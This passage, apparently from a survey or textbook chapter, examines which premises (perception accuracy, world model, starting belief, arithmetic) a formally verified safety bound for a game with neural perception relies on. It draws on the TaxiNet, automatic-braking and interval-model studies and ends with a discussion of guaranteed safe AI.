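The result holds only for one starting state. An equilibrium computed for a gap of 50 feet may not hold at 51 feet, where a network may issue a different advisory after the first second. Checking a thousand starting gaps would require a thousand trees and would still leave out the values in between.

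The result also depends on the exact transition probabilities, such as the values of ε, which a designer may know only roughly. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) addresses this problem for two-player games by treating nature as a third player that chooses the uncertain probabilities. Adalat and colleagues do not assume known probabilities and instead learn strategies from repeated play. They use confidence bounds to certify how often each agent meets its goal, but they use only an approximate search to check whether a player could gain by deviating, and this search can miss a profitable deviation.

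## What a computed guarantee establishes about a real system

Suppose an algorithm has proved a lower bound of v for the car at the crossing. To conclude that a real car using the computed strategy will achieve at least v on average, we need six more premises, about the network's input, its output, the regions computed from the network, how the world changes, the starting belief and the arithmetic. We don't need the game to have a value, because a lower bound concerns a single strategy, which secures v in the model either way.

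### The network's input is the modelled state

In the crossing game, the classifier receives four numbers, the coordinates of the top-left corners of two boxes around the pedestrian at successive moments. Yan and colleagues fix the size of each box at 0.5 by 1.5 metres and treat the coordinates as exact. In a real car, a separate detector has to find the pedestrian in each camera image and estimate the corners. The model does not include this detector, so the proof does not cover what happens if the detector misses the pedestrian and the classifier receives no coordinates.

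A camera image depends on the state s and on other conditions e, such as the light, the weather and the camera's settings. If c is the function that produces the image and p is the network that labels it, the label is p(c(s, e)). The model treats the label as a function of s alone, which is correct only if e never changes the label.

We could add e to the environment state, but this requires a formula for c, and an image gives the network far too many inputs for exact preimage methods. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Each input to TaxiNet is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers.

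A more practical option is to keep the coordinates as the state and establish a limit on the detector's error. In the game on a line, the network outputs "far" for distances in (2, 3.5). If the measured distance is always within 0.2 metres of the true one, the label is certainly "far" between 2.2 and 3.3, and certainly "near" up to 1.8 and from 3.7 up. Elsewhere both labels are possible, and letting the opponent choose between them gives a valid lower bound.

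Such a limit is a perception contract, an accuracy requirement strong enough to prove the whole system safe. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that contracts cannot quantify safety when the perception system fails to meet them. A detector that occasionally misses a pedestrian breaks any limit on its position error, so contracts suit sensors with small, bounded errors better than they suit cameras.

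### Perception is a fixed function with finitely many outputs

A trained network always gives the same label to the same image, but it may label two images taken from the same position differently. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's heading into three classes and ran TaxiNet on 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight. The network chose the correct class for 67.5% of them and the two wrong classes for 30.4% and 2.1%, which no fixed function of the heading can reproduce.

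The neuro-symbolic model can still represent such errors, because each move of the environment may have finitely many random outcomes. The modeller can add a hidden variable w to the state, redraw it each round with probabilities 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021, and let the label depend on w. The proof then covers random errors, but it relies on measured error rates.

The guarantee also depends on how perception errors are correlated over time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in three given consecutive frames is 0.001. If low sun causes all the misses and lasts for many frames, the probability is close to 0.1. The modeller can represent lasting glare by making w persist from one round to the next, but needs to know how long the glare lasts.

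The restriction to finitely many labels matters less if the controller uses only labels. TaxiNet outputs the distance from the centre line and the heading as real numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues could group these into five positions and three headings because their controller makes no finer distinctions. A controller that steers in proportion to the raw numbers would need a different model.

### The computed regions match the network

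An algorithm that guesses labels in undecided regions proves bounds for a network slightly different from the real one. Exact preimages avoid this problem for the small ReLU classifiers in the case studies. TaxiNet's preimages cannot be represented exactly as polytopes, because its last layers use the exponential linear unit, an activation function that is curved for negative inputs.

Sound over-approximations can replace exact regions if the game allows every label that remains possible. An engineer can therefore establish this premise by computation, without measuring the world, which is unusual among the six. But the result applies only to the weights the engineer analysed. Retraining the network moves the borders between labels, so the preimage and all the game values that depend on it must be recomputed.

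### The world moves as modelled

The piecewise assumptions permit many kinds of movement, but the modeller still has to choose the right one. An analysis against every opponent covers only opponents who use the actions listed in the model. In the crossing game, the pedestrian can only run towards the road or back, so the bound does not cover a pedestrian who stops in front of the car.

Small errors in a model can also matter. In the published description of the crossing game, the length of a time step is the car's change in speed divided by its acceleration, or 0.3 seconds if the car does not accelerate. If a stationary car may brake, its speed does not change, so the formula gives a step of zero seconds. The pedestrian would then not move for as long as the car kept braking. The program may handle this case differently, but a proof based on the formula would still be correct about the model.

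We can bound the effect of inaccurate probabilities. Suppose that, for every state and joint action, the true and modelled probabilities of any event at the next step differ by at most η. Two copies of the game, one true and one modelled, can then run in parallel and separate with probability at most η per step. After they separate, their remaining payoffs differ by at most U − L, the difference between the largest and smallest possible totals. For any pair of strategies, the expected payoff therefore changes by at most

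βη(U − L)/(1 − β)

With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, this is 0.9 out of a possible total of 10.

The bound is useful when the model has the wrong probability of skidding, but not when it has the wrong distance. If a car moves 0.501 metres instead of 0.5, the model gives the true next position a probability of zero, so η = 1. This error may matter little in practice, but its effect can be large if the extra millimetre takes the car across one of the network's borders. A safer model allows a range of next positions. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* does this for a braking car by dividing its states into bins and allowing moves to every bin that the real car could reach.

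### The starting belief is right

The bounds from heuristic search apply to a particular starting belief, such as one over three or five exact points, and a real agent will almost certainly start somewhere else.

The stored α-functions partly solve this problem because they also bound a plan's payoff from states outside the list. If the true distribution of starting states is b′, the plan guarantees a payoff of at least the average of its α-function under b′.

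In the stage game at the crossing, braking with probability 5/6 was worth −2.25 to a car that believed the pedestrian was near the kerb with probability 0.3. If that belief is wrong, the plan still secures at least −2.5. Driving on has a higher expected value if the car's belief is below 3/13, but its worst case is −10. Engineers who do not trust the starting belief can report the lowest value of the α-function over all possible starting states, although this number will be poor if the search concentrated on a few of them.

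### The arithmetic is right

The proofs assume exact computation with polytopes and linear programs. The prototype for the one-sided game uses the Parma Polyhedra Library for polytopes and Gurobi for linear programs. The library can calculate with exact fractions, but Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic and accepts solutions that slightly violate the constraints.

A rounded solution can make a lower bound too high. In the crossing example, suppose the solver returns p = 0.8333 instead of 5/6 and reports the value as −2.25. The car's actual payoffs are then −1.667 near the kerb and −2.4999 further back, and their average is −2.25003, so the reported bound is too high by about 0.00003. Such errors accumulate from one backup to the next.

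The repair is simple because any valid probability distribution over actions is a legitimate strategy, even if it is not quite optimal. A program can take the solver's probabilities, adjust them to sum to exactly 1, and recompute the opponent's best reply with exact fractions. The result, −2.25003 in this example, is a true lower bound no matter how inaccurate the solver was. The same method gives upper bounds if we start from the opponent's strategy.

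The deployed network also rounds its calculations, so its label may differ from that of the ideal network in the proof near a border, where two classes have almost the same score. An analyst could handle this by treating a thin strip around each border as undecided. Numerical error is a small problem compared with the gap between coordinates and images, and it is much easier to fix.

### Measured error rates in place of the network

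Several research groups that start from images replace the camera and the network together with a table of probabilities, instead of analysing the network's borders.

Păsăreanu and colleagues built the table by running TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counting how often it output each position and heading for each true one. They divided each count in this confusion matrix by its row's total to get the probability of each output. The result is a small Markov chain, whose size does not depend on the number of weights in the network. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 30 steps.

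This method closes the gap between state and image, at least for images like those in the data, but the result is no longer certain. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and say that relaxing this assumption is important future work.

The counts also give only estimates of the error rates. In 2,101 images with the aircraft turned one way, TaxiNet never reported that it was turned the other way, so the model assigns this error zero probability. But if the images are independent, the data show only that the error rate is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an aircraft that spent 30 steps in this heading class would have a 4% chance of at least one such error. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the safety of the whole system, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data,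 and the computation could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

A run-time guard reduced the risk by rejecting any image that produced a pattern of neuron values typical of the network's mistakes. The system then took another image, and aborted after too many rejections. About 82% of images passed, and the accuracy for headings on those images rose from 70% to 76%.

The same kind of model can help design a controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and Mangal, 2024) combines verification of the network with the synthesis of Markov models that describe a correct controller. This method, DeepDECS, is closer to solving a game than the TaxiNet analysis is, because it chooses decisions instead of checking a given controller. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) criticises DeepDECS for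 assuming that the training data represent the conditions in which the system operates. Its proposed extension updates the network and uses the new uncertainty estimates to compute a new controller during operation. This helps with slow changes, but a sudden change can cause harm before the update arrives.

Watson and colleagues show how much a computed guarantee depends on the data. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a separate table for each group. The network's accuracy for headings was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps each. The next table gives the worst-case probability when the aircraft has a probability of at least 0.9 of starting as described.

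| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 | 0.399 |

For an aircraft that starts centred, the pooled table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. The first row shows that the starting position also matters a great deal. Watson and colleagues do not need to know that position exactly, because the probability of an error is a linear function of the starting distribution, so a linear program can find the worst distribution that satisfies given constraints.

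They also bound the risk when nobody knows in advance how the light will change. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's distribution holds before a period and, as long as no error occurs, holds again after it. If the probability of an error in each kind of period is at most ε, then the probability of an error in k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

whatever order they come in. With ε = 0.15, the bound for three periods is 0.386. This treats the lighting much like an opponent, but one that can only choose between the conditions in the data. A table for bright and dark images does not cover fog.

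### Intervals for the error rates

An interval model replaces each estimated probability with a range, and a model checker then finds the worst system consistent with all the ranges. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* constructs the ranges in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to an obstacle into bins.
2. Use the detections in each bin to compute a confidence interval for its average detection rate.
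3. Widen the interval to allow for changes in the rate within the bin.

For example, if the detector finds the obstacle in 90 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.95. Being 95% confident about all 40 bins at once requires 99.875% confidence in each, so the intervals have to be wider. In the last step, the method fits a smooth curve to all the data and measures how much the curve changes across the bin. If it changes by 0.08, the method extends the interval by 0.08 at both ends.

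A larger bin needs less allowance for chance because it contains more data, but it needs more widening because it contains more variation. Finer bins therefore do not necessarily improve the safety estimate.

The test with the object detector YOLO11 used 181,000 labelled images from 500 simulated runs at a constant speed. In 500 further runs with the braking system, starting from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times. For every bin width, the interval model's range of safety probabilities contained the 95% confidence interval from these runs. A model with single estimates never contained the true probability, and intervals without the widening step worked only for small bins.

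The theorem behind the method guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the computed range contains the true probability. It assumes that the detection rate varies within a bin by no more than estimated from the fitted curve. This largely held in the researchers' tests, and they left a theoretical study for later. The confidence intervals also treat images as independent, although each run contributed about 362 images and neighbouring frames look alike. If failures tend to cluster, the intervals are too narrow.

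Intervals account for limited data from one environment, but they do not show whether the same ranges fit another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a test for this. The method builds an interval model from data in one environment and computes a lower bound on its safety. It then uses runs recorded in the new environment to update a Bayesian belief about the error rates there, and calculates the probability that these rates lie inside the model's intervals.

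Suppose the model allows detection rates from 0.8 to 0.95. If we initially treat all rates as equally likely and the detector succeeds on 88 of 100 new images, the probability that the true rate is in this range is about 97%. If it succeeds on only 70, the probability is about 1%, and the safety bound computed from the model is of little use.

The guarantee combines the probability that the new environment fits the model with the probability that a run is safe if it does. If the first is 90% and the second is at least 95%, the overall probability of a safe run is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Wider intervals in the model make a fit more likely but lower the safety bound. In tests on a simulated waypoint task and on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It requires labelled data from the new environment,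 so it cannot certify a system for conditions where no such data exist.

### Generated images

Researchers can keep the perception network p in the analysis by using a generative model. They train a second network, the generator G, to produce a realistic image from a state s and a few additional numbers z that control details such as light and texture. The label is then p(G(s, z)), which depends on a handful of numbers instead of 216,000.

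If both networks use only ReLUs, so does their combination, and its preimages are again unions of polytopes. In principle, the methods for neuro-symbolic games could then treat z as part of the environment state. For TaxiNet, with two state variables and two numbers in z, the combined network would have four inputs, the same number as the pedestrian classifier. But it would still contain all the units of both networks, and computing exact preimages is already slow for networks with a few dozen units.

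The resulting proof would cover every image that the generator can produce, including combinations of position and light that are missing from the data, which is more than a confusion matrix covers. But it would not cover real images that the generator cannot produce, such as one with a raindrop on the lens or a puddle in view if the training images had neither. Păsăreanu and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier method for verifying image-based controllers with a generative model, saying it lacks a proof that the abstraction is sound. Measuring how closely generated images resemble real ones would make the guarantee depend on a statistical assumption again.

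### What changes when there is an opponent

The image-based studies of TaxiNet, automatic braking and the hill-climbing car each analyse a single agent. Applying their error rates to a game is harder because an opponent can influence which errors occur.

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian 90% of the time on average over a bin, but only 50% of the time in one tenth of the bin, where a parked van blocks part of the view. The detector misses a pedestrian who wanders at random in 10% of frames, but a pedestrian modelled as trying to cause a collision can stay next to the van and be missed in half of them. A table with a rate of 0.9 for the whole bin therefore doesn't give a valid worst case. The widened intervals would be valid if they reached down to 0.5, but a smooth curve fitted to distance alone would probably not show the drop.

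An opponent may also change the image, for example by wearing dark clothing at night. The distribution of images then depends on the opponent's strategy, so data from ordinary pedestrians no longer represent it. A modeller can add such choices to the opponent's actions and measure a separate error rate for each, much as Watson and colleagues do for light and dark. The error rates can also be intervals, with nature as an additional player that picks values within them. These extensions would protect only against choices the modeller anticipated.

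### Proofs about models and claims about the world

These results bear on a wider dispute about whether mathematical proofs can support safety claims about AI in the physical world. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world. Critics object that such a proof concerns only the model, and that no proof can establish that the model matches reality. For perception, the evidence supports the critics. TaxiNet's error rates come from photographs, and the computed risk rose from 3% to 55% when the light changed. But an interval model can be useful without matching reality in every detail. It only has to contain the true error rates, and Peper and colleagues show that testers can estimate how likely this is. A proof of this kind cannot justify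 certainty about a real vehicle, but it can turn measured error rates for single images into a bound on the risk of a whole journey, which the network's accuracy alone does not provide.
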